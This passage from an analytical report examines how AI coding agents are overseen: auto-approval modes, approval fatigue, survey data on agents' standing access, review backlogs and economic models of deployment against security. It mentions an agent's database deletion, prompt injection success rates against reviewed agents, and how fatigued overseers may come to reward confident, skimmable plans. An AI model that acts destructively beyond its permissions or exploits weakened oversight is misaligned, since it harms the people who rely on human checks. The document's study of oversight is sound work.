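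Codex's default did not change along with Claude Code's. The user was still Codex's default reviewer in May, according to *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026), a post on a programmer's blog. A week before Claude Code's default changed in August, OpenAI made Auto-review easier to select but left it optional (*Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026)). Just after Anthropic's change, OpenAI tightened some of Codex's permissions. By the end of August, it had removed an older setting called "full-auto" and made the sandbox block any request for a file whose permissions it could not determine (*Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026)). OpenAI may have felt less need to change its default because the sandbox already spares users most prompts.

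Competition could explain the timing of the three launches, but so could a problem that every company shared and could solve once models were good enough to judge each other's actions. Vorwerck's article gives some support to the second explanation. Before auto mode existed, the engineer at Nuro had begun building his own version, which sent each pending action to a small AI model and passed sensitive ones to a person. He had no coding agent to sell, but his colleagues hated the permission prompts, and Nuro considered it too dangerous to let them skip permissions entirely.

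Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote about fatigue, safety and longer periods of uninterrupted work, and neither gave a rival's launch as a reason. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic unchains Claude Code with auto mode* (2026) likewise described the launch as part of a trend towards fewer approvals to raise productivity. Companies seldom announce that they are copying a competitor, so their silence is only weak evidence that competition played no part. However, their different defaults are some evidence against a simple race to remove approvals.

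The companies do compete over safety claims. Anthropic's August announcement included a comparison it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside tester. None of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but 5.83% succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. Most of the gap came from the models themselves rather than the reviewers. With all permission checks off, 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the Claude models on average, compared with 19.03% against OpenAI's model. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

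Such comparisons are a small example of competition rewarding reliability, as Askell and colleagues hoped it would. The comparisons help buyers only if someone other than the seller can check them.

### Whether people can still oversee agents

Approval fatigue develops within a single session. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that using agents also does lasting damage to people's ability to oversee them. Overseers need to know the work, follow what the agent is doing and judge when something is wrong. People keep these skills by practising them, and an agent takes over most of the practice. As the agent improves, people step in less often and are less prepared when they need to. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

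Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. A tired overseer approves plans that are short, confidently worded and easy to skim. If a developer counts those approvals as successes, the next system may produce more such plans, which people will examine even less.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives the user a document to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise one step of a plan already under way. A second objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that reading an explanation takes the same attention that overseers are losing, and that a fluent explanation can increase misplaced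 trust.

The case for fatigue is stronger than the case for lasting loss of skill. Much of the evidence for lasting loss comes from programmers' accounts of their own experience or from other uses of AI, including a brain-activity study of people who wrote essays with a language model. Anthropic's testers got worse within a session, but this does not show that anyone's skills declined over months. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than newer users do, which is mild evidence that some people go on supervising in a different way. A convincing test would follow the same programmers for a year and measure how well they find planted errors without an agent's help.

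Automatic approval could improve or weaken oversight. An employee who sees three prompts a day instead of 300 can give each one proper attention, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend saving people's attention for decisions that need it. But those three are likely to be the hardest cases, and the employee will not have been following the work. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep going without asking clarifying questions, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Anthropic's February study had called an agent's own pauses an important kind of oversight and found that Claude asked clarifying questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

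As remedies, Mitchell and colleagues propose that overseers write down their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, take regular breaks, rotate between tasks and sometimes do the work without AI. Employers could also assign approval to someone who does not benefit from the action, so that a programmer in a hurry is not the only check on their own agent.

Most of these remedies take time, and competition could discourage companies from adopting them. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI. A developer that adds such features may lose customers to one that does not. An organisation that deploys agents and rotates its reviewers pays for extra hours of work that its rivals avoid. Mitchell and colleagues give no example of a company that dropped a remedy because of competition.

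One of the cheaper remedies is to plant known errors and see whether overseers catch them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. A shop could add one false refund claim a week to its approval prompts and count how many its employees reject. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge its staff's performance.

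## 2026: organisations grant access faster than they can review it

Automatic approval determines whether an agent may take a particular action, but the harm a wrong approval can do depends on the credentials the organisation has already given the agent. Surveys from 2026 suggest that many organisations give agents broad access before their security staff have reviewed it. The surveys provide much less evidence about why organisations do this, and most come from companies that sell a solution to the problem.

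### What the surveys found

In March, Delinea published the largest survey, which covered more than 2,000 IT decision-makers who were already using or piloting AI. Delinea sells software that controls who can log in to a company's systems and what they can do there. *Delinea Report Finds 90% of Organizations Pressure Security Teams to Loosen Identity* (Ordman, 2026) reports that 90% of organisations press their security teams to relax these controls for AI projects.

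1Password, best known for its password manager, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American companies in May and June. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, 40% of the programmers gave agents persistent access, also called standing access. 1Password's *Survey AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* defines persistent access as access that nobody revokes when a task is complete. On 28 July the company launched a product that removes standing access, and SiliconANGLE (2026) repeated the 40% figure in its report on the launch.

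In October, Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* covered a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. The article names no sponsor, but the expert it quotes works for Illumio. Illumio's *Global study exposes critical gap between cyberattack detection and containment* promotes microsegmentation, which divides a network into small zones so intruders can't move freely between them.

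The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveyed 536 IT and security professionals, according to Kiteworks' *The 2026 SANS AI Survey* (2026). Backslash Security, one of the sponsors, published some of the results in its own *The 2026 SANS AI Survey* (2026).

Neither Delinea's press release nor the article on the October survey prints the exact questions, so the table gives the answers as published.

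| Sponsor and what it sells | Sample | Answer as published | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinea: identity and access software | Over 2,000 IT decision-makers | The organisation presses security teams to loosen identity controls for AI | 90% | Pressure from an unknown source |
| Delinea | Same | It lacks workable alternatives to standing access for agents and other software accounts | 59% | Poor access-control tools |
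| 1Password: password and access management | Programmers among 1,000 staff | They grant agents persistent access to systems or credentials | 40% | Loose access |
| Not named | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | They let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed a person's approval a year ago | 70% | Growth in authority |
| Not named | Same | They deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards | 62% | Deployment before checks |
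| Backslash Security and others: security products | 536 IT and security professionals | They cannot see where AI is running or what it can reach | 63% | Poor visibility |

If the two largest samples were random, chance alone would shift their results by less than three percentage points. The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. In Delinea's survey, "pressure" may cover both a manager who once asked for an exception and a chief executive who orders one every week. The 70% may include organisations that let an agent sort emails without asking first.

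Far fewer organisations let agents take riskier actions unchecked. In the October survey, about three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production environment without anyone checking its work. In a survey by Darktrace, which sells AI security software, only 14% of security professionals let AI take remedial action on its own in their security operations, while 70% required a person's approval. Check Point's *Cloud Security, 2026* (2026) found that 64% of organisations had agents in pilot or production, including 12% that gave them privileged access to core systems. Many organisations have probably given agents more authority, but most of them still seem to keep people in charge of the most dangerous actions.

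Respondents' confidence in their own controls also depends on what they are asked. In Delinea's survey, 87% considered their identity security ready for AI, but 46% called their governance of AI systems deficient, so at least 33% gave both answers. In the October survey, 84% said they could see how AI systems reach data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

Among programmers who use agents, 33% told 1Password that their company had suffered a breach or security incident tied to software accounts with too much access. Agents at the surveyed companies reached roughly twice as much data as anyone had approved. Both figures are respondents' own estimates, and a company that cannot trace its agents' actions will struggle to count incidents or measure how much unapproved data its agents reach.

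Independent evidence on agents' access is scarce. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, told Help Net Security that no large long-term studies yet compare incident rates under different security frameworks (*AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*). Academic researchers have better data on a related check, whether a second person reviews changes to a company's software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. They also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request.

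*On Autopilot?* (2026) found even less review in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Of the merged pull requests that a person had written with AI, 79% had no review or comment from anyone else. Many open-source projects have no customers to lose, which suggests that review can be limited even without commercial competition. Neither study measured what an agent could access, but both recorded people's actions instead of relying on what people told a security company.

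### Whether any survey measures competitive pressure

None of these results is about competition with rivals. Delinea's 90% comes closest, and its full report is titled "Uncovering the Hidden Risks of the AI Race". But the pressure could come from fear of a competitor, a chief executive's enthusiasm or a programmer who doesn't want to wait for a password. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports another 1Password result, that employers expect or encourage 65% of programmers to use agents, while only 33% of programmers have a secure way to do so. This result measures pressure from employers, as in Lütke's email to Shopify's staff, but the employers' reasons are unknown.

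The experts who commented on the surveys mostly offered explanations other than competition, such as convenience and habit. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Help Net Security that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that nobody wants to disrupt a workflow that has become useful. He said organisations plan to tighten access once they understand the agent better, but rarely do. Jason Meller of 1Password similarly argued that people will use secure methods only if they are also the easy ones. Help Net Security added that companies want their programmers to deliver code on a tight schedule. Competition can tighten schedules, though companies without competitors also set deadlines.

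Delinea's 59% figure supports the explanation that access-control tools are poor. All three companies favour this explanation and have an interest in it, because customers who blame poor tools may buy better ones.

Some evidence also suggests that buyers resist the pressure. Okta's *Survey* (2026), based on a study of 150 people, reports that companies are keen to automate but will not sacrifice security to do it. Okta sells identity software and was advising other software suppliers on how to win these buyers. If this finding is right, a supplier can gain customers by offering tighter controls, as Askell and colleagues hoped. But a buyer who insists on security when choosing a product may still grant an agent too much access when a project is late.

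A better survey would ask organisations whether they had shortened or skipped a security review in the past year because a competitor had deployed an agent. It would also ask organisations with no competitors, such as regional water companies, whether they had shortened or skipped any reviews. If they had done so just as often, competition would be a poor explanation for the skipped reviews.

### The US defence department's memorandum

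On 9 January 2026, the secretary of the US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, sent senior officials an AI strategy memorandum. It describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The memorandum turns this view into specific orders:

- The department's digital and AI office must arrange for suppliers' latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. This is to be a "primary procurement criterion" when the department buys models in future.
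- Officials must eliminate "blockers" in several areas. These include testing and evaluation, certification, and authorisations to operate, which are the formal approvals a system needs before it runs on the department's networks.
- A Barrier Removal Board will meet every month, with authority to waive any requirement that is not set by statute.
- Anyone who refuses the AI office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days.

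The orders cover AI agents as well as chatbots. One of the strategy's seven leading projects develops agents for battle management, and another is to produce a "playbook" for deploying agents in office work. Each project had six months to give its first demonstration.

A limit of 30 days from a model's public release would be a large change. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) points out that Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in the government's Top Secret cloud. That case was unusually difficult because the cloud has no connection to outside networks. But even an ordinary six-week security review would exceed the limit unless reviewers could start before the release. Measuring a single model's time horizon, as METR does, would take up a quarter to a half of the 30 days.

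The memorandum also creates competition among teams inside the department and among contractors outside it. Officials are to rank projects by speed and impact, and to base future funding mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for the mission. A team that stops for a long review will have less use to show. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, draws contractors' attention to the 30-day criterion. A developer that needs longer to prepare a model for military networks could lose a contract to a faster competitor.

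Air University's *War Department SWAT team removes barriers to efficient AI development* quotes Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that such barriers, including testing, "are now treated as operational risks".

This is the clearest evidence so far that rivalry can lead an organisation to shorten its checks, because the same document gives the race as the reason and names the checks to remove. However, the rivals are military adversaries, whom the public text does not name, and losing a war is different from losing customers. The order also does not show what officials did afterwards. The board may have waived very little, legal requirements still apply, and the memorandum calls for agents that are secure as well as quick to deploy. Because a defence department has rivals of its own, public bodies are not always a good comparison group for companies under competitive pressure.

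### What happens to review when output doubles

Reviews can also fall behind because there is too much to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized company that sells software to other businesses, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

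The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active programmers averaged 21.2 pull requests each per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The total number of pull requests grew faster than this average because more programmers were submitting them.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing them, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
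| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Human reviewers did more work even though the percentages fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a written comment from a reviewer rose from 39 to about 65, slightly faster than the number of reviewers, so each reviewer was doing at least as much as before. But the total number of pull requests grew faster still, and the number that nobody except the author had reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

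Waiting times followed a similar pattern. Before the increase, 90% of the pull requests that received a written comment went from first draft to completion within about 63 hours. This figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company shortened its overall waiting time by letting more changes bypass these reviews, including some that software approved automatically. Interviews with programmers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) similarly suggest that a growing volume of code leads teams to adopt AI review, though the paper's statistical evidence shows only a correlation.

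Less human review did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and programmers were not unusually likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. Perhaps many of the earlier human reviews had achieved little, since people approved about half of all pull requests without comment throughout the study. But as He and colleagues point out, counting reversals and bug fixes misses security incidents and code that will be hard to maintain.

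Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, AI-written ones were as likely as others to get a human review. The 8.1-point gap in the public code may therefore reflect who uses AI and for what kind of change. At this company, the extra volume reduced scrutiny of all changes, whether or not AI wrote them.

The study is weak evidence about competition because He et al. do not report why the company set its target, and output hardly changed when the target was announced. Each programmer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and then kept growing with use. The researchers' more cautious estimate is that AI use had multiplied a programmer's output by 1.46 by April 2026, and that company-wide changes account for the rest of the doubling. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case, because it was enthusiastic about AI and did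 not limit spending on the tools.

### Why a small increase can overwhelm a review team

A security team that examines agents' access faces the same problem. Every new agent, connector or model can require another review, and staff who build agents with AI's help can produce more of them. Suppose a team can clear 22 reviews a week and receives 20 requests a week. If *μ* is the number it can clear and *λ* the number that arrive, the simplest queueing model gives the average time from request to completed review as

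1 / (*μ* − *λ*) weeks.

With 20 arrivals, this is 1 / (22 − 20), or half a week. One more request a week doubles it to a full week, although the workload grows by only 5%. If arrivals double from 20 to 40, the formula no longer applies, because the backlog grows by 18 requests every week. After ten weeks, about 180 requests are waiting, and a new one waits about eight weeks for review.

The formula assumes that:

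- requests arrive at random, at a steady average rate;
- review times vary randomly around a steady average, with many short reviews and a few long ones;
- the team works as a single reviewer, on one request at a time and in order of arrival;
- nobody withdraws a request or skips the queue; and
- the queue has run long enough for the averages to settle, which can take many months when a team is this close to its limit.

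Real teams differ in ways that change the numbers. If every review took the same time, the averages would be about 0.27 weeks with 20 arrivals and 0.52 weeks with 21. With 40 arrivals, the backlog would still grow by 18 a week, because its growth depends only on the arrival and review rates.

To bring the wait back to half a week with 40 requests arriving each week, the team would have to complete 42 reviews a week. The organisation could nearly double the review team or cut the average time per review by almost half. It could also let 20 of the 40 requests go ahead without a review, which is close to what the company described by He and colleagues did with its code.

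A monopoly whose staff built twice as many agents would face the same backlog, but competition affects how managers respond to it. If a rival has already deployed a similar agent, the organisation loses more by waiting eight weeks, and a manager has a stronger reason to skip the queue than to hire and train more reviewers. Whether skipping the queue is sensible depends on what the agent could damage.

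### Controls that do not wait for a reviewer

Some controls, such as permission systems, work when an agent acts, so they do not delay each deployment. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research ranked possible improvements to AI security, and placed better permission systems for agents third in importance. Several of the researchers who wrote the paper disclose that they work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

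The online shop's refund agent, which pays refunds below $50 on its own, could use four of these controls.

The first is to replace standing access with short-lived credentials. OpenAI recommends doing this in two steps. When a customer's complaint starts a task, the shop's software creates a digital pass that records which agent is working, on whose behalf and for what purpose. The agent's software then exchanges this pass for a narrower credential, which might let the agent open one customer's file and make payments on one order for ten minutes. An agent with no access to other customers' files cannot copy someone else's address into a reply. Anyone who steals the credential can use it only on that file and order, and for no more than ten minutes.

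The credential does not prevent a wrong refund on that order. Expiry can also cause failures if nobody tracks it. A network administrator in 1Password's survey described a major outage that began when an agent used an expired credential. The cause took a long time to trace because the company had almost no records of what its software accounts did.

The shop can also write the agent's permissions as rules that a program can test. The payment system could allow a refund only if the case is open, the customer in the case placed the order, and the day's total stays below its limit. The amount would have to be below $50 and no more than

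price paid − earlier refunds on the same order.

A tester could try refunds of $49 and $51, a second refund for the same kettle and a refund on a closed case. Software can repeat these tests in seconds whenever somebody changes a rule, so they don't have to wait for the security team.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), by two researchers at Huawei, proposes a way to add such rules to a company's existing permissions without rewriting them. An employee delegates a task to an agent under conditions, such as an expiry time or a particular network. If the agent passes part of the task to a second agent, the second gets narrower authority than the first. Ordinary access tokens are poorly suited to this because their contents stay fixed after they are issued. Ibrahim and Li prove mathematically that their additions leave the existing permissions intact, but they measured the system's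 speed on artificial data.

Rules enforce only the conditions that someone thought to include. A $45 refund for a kettle that isn't broken meets every condition above. So does a refund caused by a prompt injection, if the attacker is a real customer with an open case.

*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes Google's plan for a system that decides at the moment of access, so that it can take more of the situation into account. The system allows, denies or challenges each request to read or change a particular item. Fixed rules set the minimum level of protection. An AI system then also challenges requests that look unusual, for instance by asking for a justification or a manager's approval.

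In one example, a sales agent tries to open a secret strategy document. An older system that checks only the person, the device and the application would allow this. The new system also takes into account that the employee who assigned the task handles only financial services customers in one region and has no apparent need for the document. Similarly, the shop's system could challenge a refund to a card that did not pay for the order, or a sudden run of refunds to new accounts.

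Each challenge requires a person to make a decision. If the agent handles 2,000 refunds a week and the system challenges 5% of them, employees have 100 requests to review and may start approving them without reading them. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue for stricter limits on actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a database or sending an email outside the company. By that standard, the shop has more reason to challenge a change of bank details than a $10 refund. The AI system can still miss a dangerous request that looks normal, and fraudsters will try to make theirs look normal.

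The fourth control reduces an agent's authority when the evidence for it weakens. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to the present situation. Suppose the shop allowed refunds below $50 because the agent had handled 500 test cases well. If the supplier then changes the model, the test results are still valid but describe a different agent. Even if nobody at the shop noticed that the old review had expired, the system would automatically move the agent back to the second level, where an employee approves each refund, until the new model had passed the same tests.

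A reduction in an agent's authority has to apply to work already under way. Shajari gives each state of an agent's authority a version number. If the agent requests a $45 refund under version 41 and its authority is reduced before the payment goes through, the payment system rejects the refund because the current version is 42.

Shajari tested this method only in a simulated trading system and does not claim that it prevents harm elsewhere. The method cannot react to a problem that no software measures, such as customers who have learned which false stories the agent believes. The shop must also decide in advance which tests justify which level of authority. If the tests take a week to repeat, employees will have to approve refunds during that week.

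None of these sources measures how long the controls take to build in an ordinary company. The available evidence is a mixture of advertising, advice and early research:

| Control | Limit on the refund agent | What still gets through | Evidence on time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials | One order, for ten minutes | A wrong refund on that order | Delinea advertises weeks for its own product |
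| Testable rules | Set amounts, open cases and a daily total | A false claim for $45 | Nandakumara advises enforcing one boundary within a quarter |
| Decisions at the moment of access | Extra checks on unusual refunds | Fraud that looks normal | Google is still moving to its new system |
| Authority that depends on evidence | Back to manual approval after a model change | Problems that no test measures | Shajari has tested a version in simulation |

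A single boundary can be quick to add if the systems behind it allow one. Replit began separating its customers' real and test databases within days of the July 2025 deletion. A system that judges each request in context takes much longer to build. It has to answer almost instantly, so the company must prepare the relevant facts beforehand, including what each employee is working on and how sensitive each file is. Google introduced the security model behind Beyond Zero in 2014, and in 2026 Valente and Zalewski still described Beyond Zero partly as a vision for the future.

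## When a more capable agent should be given more authority

A company whose access controls are months from completion has to decide how to use a better agent until then. The better agent is more useful, but if it needs wider access, an attacker who takes control of it can do more damage. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) shows that a company weighing these effects can sensibly respond to a better model by using it less.

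### Choi's model of one company

The company chooses α, how widely it deploys AI, and *d*, how much it spends on security. In the short run it cannot change three other quantities:

- θ is the capability of the AI.
- μ is the company's readiness, such as trained staff and orderly processes, which makes AI more useful without adding to the damage from a break-in.
- λ is the severity of the loss if an attacker gets in. Good containment, such as keeping data in separate stores, lowers it.

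The company's profit is

π = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + *d*)] × λαθ − *d*.

The first term is the value of the work the AI does. The second is the cost of reorganising the company around it, which rises faster the further deployment spreads. The third is the expected loss from a break-in, which is the chance that an attack succeeds, α/(α + *d*), times the damage it does, λαθ. The damage depends on capability because Choi assumes that companies give a more capable system more authority. The last term is what the company spends on security.

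To find the best choice, first hold α fixed. An extra unit of security spending reduces the expected loss by λα²θ/(α + *d*)². The company should keep spending until this saving falls to 1, which happens when α + *d* = α√(λθ). It therefore spends

*d* = α(√(λθ) − 1),

provided λθ is above 1. (Below that, security spending costs more than it saves.) The expected loss is then α√(λθ), and the loss and the security bill together come to α(2√(λθ) − 1). Putting this into the profit function gives

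π = [θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)]α − α²/2,

which is highest at

α* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ).

The table shows the results for μ = 4. The units are arbitrary, so only the comparisons matter.

| Capability θ | Best deployment α* at λ = 4 | Profit at λ = 4 | Best deployment α* at λ = 1 | Profit at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 32 |

At λ = 4, deployment first falls and then rises as the AI's capability θ increases. Raising θ from 1 to 4 adds 3 to the value of each unit of deployment but 4 to its security cost. Raising it from 4 to 9 adds 5 to the value and again 4 to the cost. Deployment stops falling and starts rising at θ = λ. At λ = 1, the company is already at that point when θ = 1, so every further improvement increases deployment.

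The dip also affects which model the company should buy. At λ = 4, a company with a θ = 1 system would lose money by upgrading to any system with θ between 1 and 9.

### Containment and authority

Better containment permits more deployment because each unit puts less at risk and costs less to defend. Lowering λ from 4 to 1 raises α* by 2 at θ = 1 and by 6 at θ = 9, so containment is worth more when the agent is more capable. For a company at θ = 4 and λ = 4, better containment would raise profit from 0.5 to 12.5, while buying a θ = 9 model would raise it only to 2. These profits exclude the price of either improvement. Choi also shows that a company may sensibly leave some weakness in its containment if each further improvement costs more than the last.

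The dip in deployment depends on authority growing with capability. Suppose the company applies least privilege and gives every model only the authority that a θ = 1 system would have. The damage is then λα, and the best deployment becomes α* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√λ. At λ = 4, this gives 2, 5 and 10 for the three levels of capability, instead of 2, 1 and 2. The company can use a better model more widely without giving it more authority. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) similarly defines an agent's allowed autonomy by how much accountability the organisation will accept for it, regardless of what the agent can technically do.

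The recovery at θ = 9 is less certain than the dip. If authority grew with the square of capability, a company at λ = 4 would stop deploying AI altogether before θ reached 2 and would not start again. Nobody knows which assumption about authority is more realistic because, as Choi points out, no existing dataset records how much authority organisations give to systems of different capability.

The model covers one company over one period, and its attackers do not adapt. It includes break-ins but not the harm an agent can do through its own mistakes. Most importantly for this report, the company has no competitors. Choi suggests that competitors could push a company to adopt a stronger system it would otherwise reject, but leaves this for later work. The model can therefore serve as a benchmark for what a company would do without competitors.

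Even that company can deploy too much if part of the damage falls on others. Suppose λ = 1 for the company, but outsiders lose three dollars for every dollar it loses. Counting everyone's losses, λ is 4. At θ = 4, the company chooses a deployment of 5, but 1 would be best overall. A regulator who could limit deployment but not influence the company's security spending would do best to allow no deployment.

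### What a six-week review is worth

A simpler calculation brings in a rival. Its figures are an illustration and do not come from any company or study.

The online shop wants to let its refund agent correct invoices and change bank details. A security review would take six weeks, and each week without the agent costs the shop $50,000 in lost gains, or $300,000 in total. The review would lower the chance of a $20 million loss from 5% to 2%, which reduces the expected loss by $600,000, twice the cost of the review.

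Now suppose $12 million of the loss would fall on customers whose bank details leak. The shop would bear only $8 million, so the review would save it $240,000 but cost it $300,000. The shop skips the review, even though the review would save the shop and its customers together $300,000 more than it costs.

Suppose instead that the shop bears the whole loss, but a rival would launch during those six weeks and take business worth a further $400,000. The review now costs $700,000 and saves $600,000, so the shop skips it again. If the rival also delayed its launch by six weeks, both would do the review, much as both players in the two-player race game can gain from playing Safe. Most of the $400,000 is not a loss to society, because it goes to the rival.

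A shop might skip a review because its customers would bear the losses, or because its rival might not wait. The two cases look the same from outside but need different remedies. In the first, making the shop pay for its customers' losses would restore the review. That wouldn't help in the second, where the shop already bears the whole loss and needs some assurance that its rival will wait too.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

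A real shop wouldn't know that a review lowers its risk from 5% to 2%. But it only needs to know whether the review lowers the risk by more than 1.5 percentage points, or 3.5 points if the rival is about to launch, for the review to be worth doing. Even this is hard to judge from experience. If each unreviewed launch has a 5% chance of causing a serious loss, a shop still has a 36% chance of getting through 20 of them without one. A manager may therefore feel safe after 20 clean launches, even though the next is as risky as the first.

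The shop is also uncertain about the agent itself. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses when a person who is unsure of an AI's accuracy, values or available actions should delegate to it. The paper proves that handing over every possible decision requires near-perfect agreement in values. Much less agreement is needed to hand over only one kind of decision.

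In one of their examples, a person who thinks rain is 50% likely will be offered a bet on it, and she can let an agent decide whether to take it. The agent always puts the chance of rain at 60% or 40%. She believes that rain is certain whenever it gives 60% and impossible whenever it gives 40%, so she considers it far too cautious. The agent will turn down some bets that she would want to take if she knew its estimate. She should still let it choose, because it will never do worse than she would on her own, but that is no reason to let it manage her savings too.

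Giving an agent more authority also changes the problems it faces. A refund agent with access to bank details will attract fraudsters who had no interest in a $40 refund. Its good record on refunds is therefore weak evidence about how it would handle bank details. Herrmann and colleagues assume that the person and the AI are both perfectly rational, and they don't test any real agents. Their argument still supports granting authority one task at a time, with separate evidence for each.

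### How a limited trial changes the choice

The shop could also run a pilot instead of launching at once or waiting six weeks. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares these three options. The pilot beats waiting exactly when the expected value of what the company learns exceeds the pilot's cost. Faster progress in AI can strengthen the case for holding back from full deployment, because a system built around today's model may capture only part of the next model's improvement. Tewari works at an investment firm, and the paper's model is not based on data and does not include competitors.

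In that model, a company can lose no more on a pilot than the pilot cost. An agent that can leak data or empty an account during its first week can cause larger losses, so the shop has to limit them itself by restricting the trial to actions it can reverse. *Separating Capability from Permission* cites commands to an industrial chemical process as an example of actions that nobody can undo.

For the refund agent, the billing system could hold every change of bank details for 24 hours and keep the old details, so that an employee can cancel the change. It could also give the agent access to only one customer's file at a time, because a leak can't be undone. The security staff would do their six-week review during the trial.

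Suppose the trial delivers 60% of the agent's normal gains and keeps 60% of the business that the rival would otherwise take. Suppose also that mistakes during the trial cost the shop $10,000 on average. The table adds up the lost gains, the lost business and the shop's share of the expected losses.

| Situation | Launch at once | Review first | Limited trial during the review |
|---|---|---|---|
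| The shop bears the whole loss and has no rival | $1,000,000 | $700,000 | $530,000 |
| $12 million of the loss falls on customers | $400,000 | $460,000 | $290,000 |
| A rival is about to launch | $1,000,000 | $1,100,000 | $690,000 |
| Both | $400,000 | $860,000 | $450,000 |

The trial is the cheapest option in the first three rows, so the shop no longer has a reason to skip the review in the two where it otherwise would. With a rival and losses that fall on customers, the shop still does best by launching at once, unless the trial delivers just over two-thirds of the benefit instead of 60%. The table doesn't count the value of anything the shop learns from the trial.

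Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much that learning can matter. In a model with two periods, AI brings a benefit *b* in each period, but with probability *q* it also does damage *h*, which is larger than *b*. The more widely people adopt the AI in the first period, the more likely they are to discover any damage. If they can abandon it afterwards, adopting it fully is worthwhile when

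*q* ≤ (1 + δ)*b* / (*h* + δ*b*),

where δ is the weight given to the second period. (The manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own proof leads to a plus.) If adoption is irreversible, full adoption at the start is best only when

*q* ≤ *b* / [(1 + δ)*h* − δ*b*].

With *b* = 1, *h* = 4 and δ = 0.9, someone who ignored learning would adopt the AI if the chance of damage was below 25%. If adoption is reversible, the limit rises to 39%, because a bad result causes only one period of damage. If adoption is irreversible, the limit falls to 15%, and above that it is better to start on a smaller scale or not at all.

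This argument supports speed as well as caution. If the shop can reverse every action, it learns more from a large trial than from a small one. But Gans assumes that people discover harm through use. If researchers can discover it in a laboratory, or if it takes time to appear, the case for waiting is stronger. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds that society should adopt a technology gradually while learning about its risks. Faster improvement can even call for slower adoption if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. That condition resembles the one behind Choi's dip.

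*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from use with learning from the passage of time. A shop might need thousands of refunds to discover that its agent misreads one rule, and three months to discover that customers are disputing the payments. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend that the regulator cap how fast a company may expand its use of a technology, and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. They prove that this gives the best worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or how much of the harm it ignores. Their model also has only one company, so it does not show how a cap would affect a race between companies.

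*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a research tool that already expands authority in this way. Its agents can read files and edit the user's own workflow and data folders without approval, but need approval to write anywhere else or submit a computing job. The tool's developers want evidence that an agent can reliably resubmit repaired jobs without human correction before they let it do so unattended.

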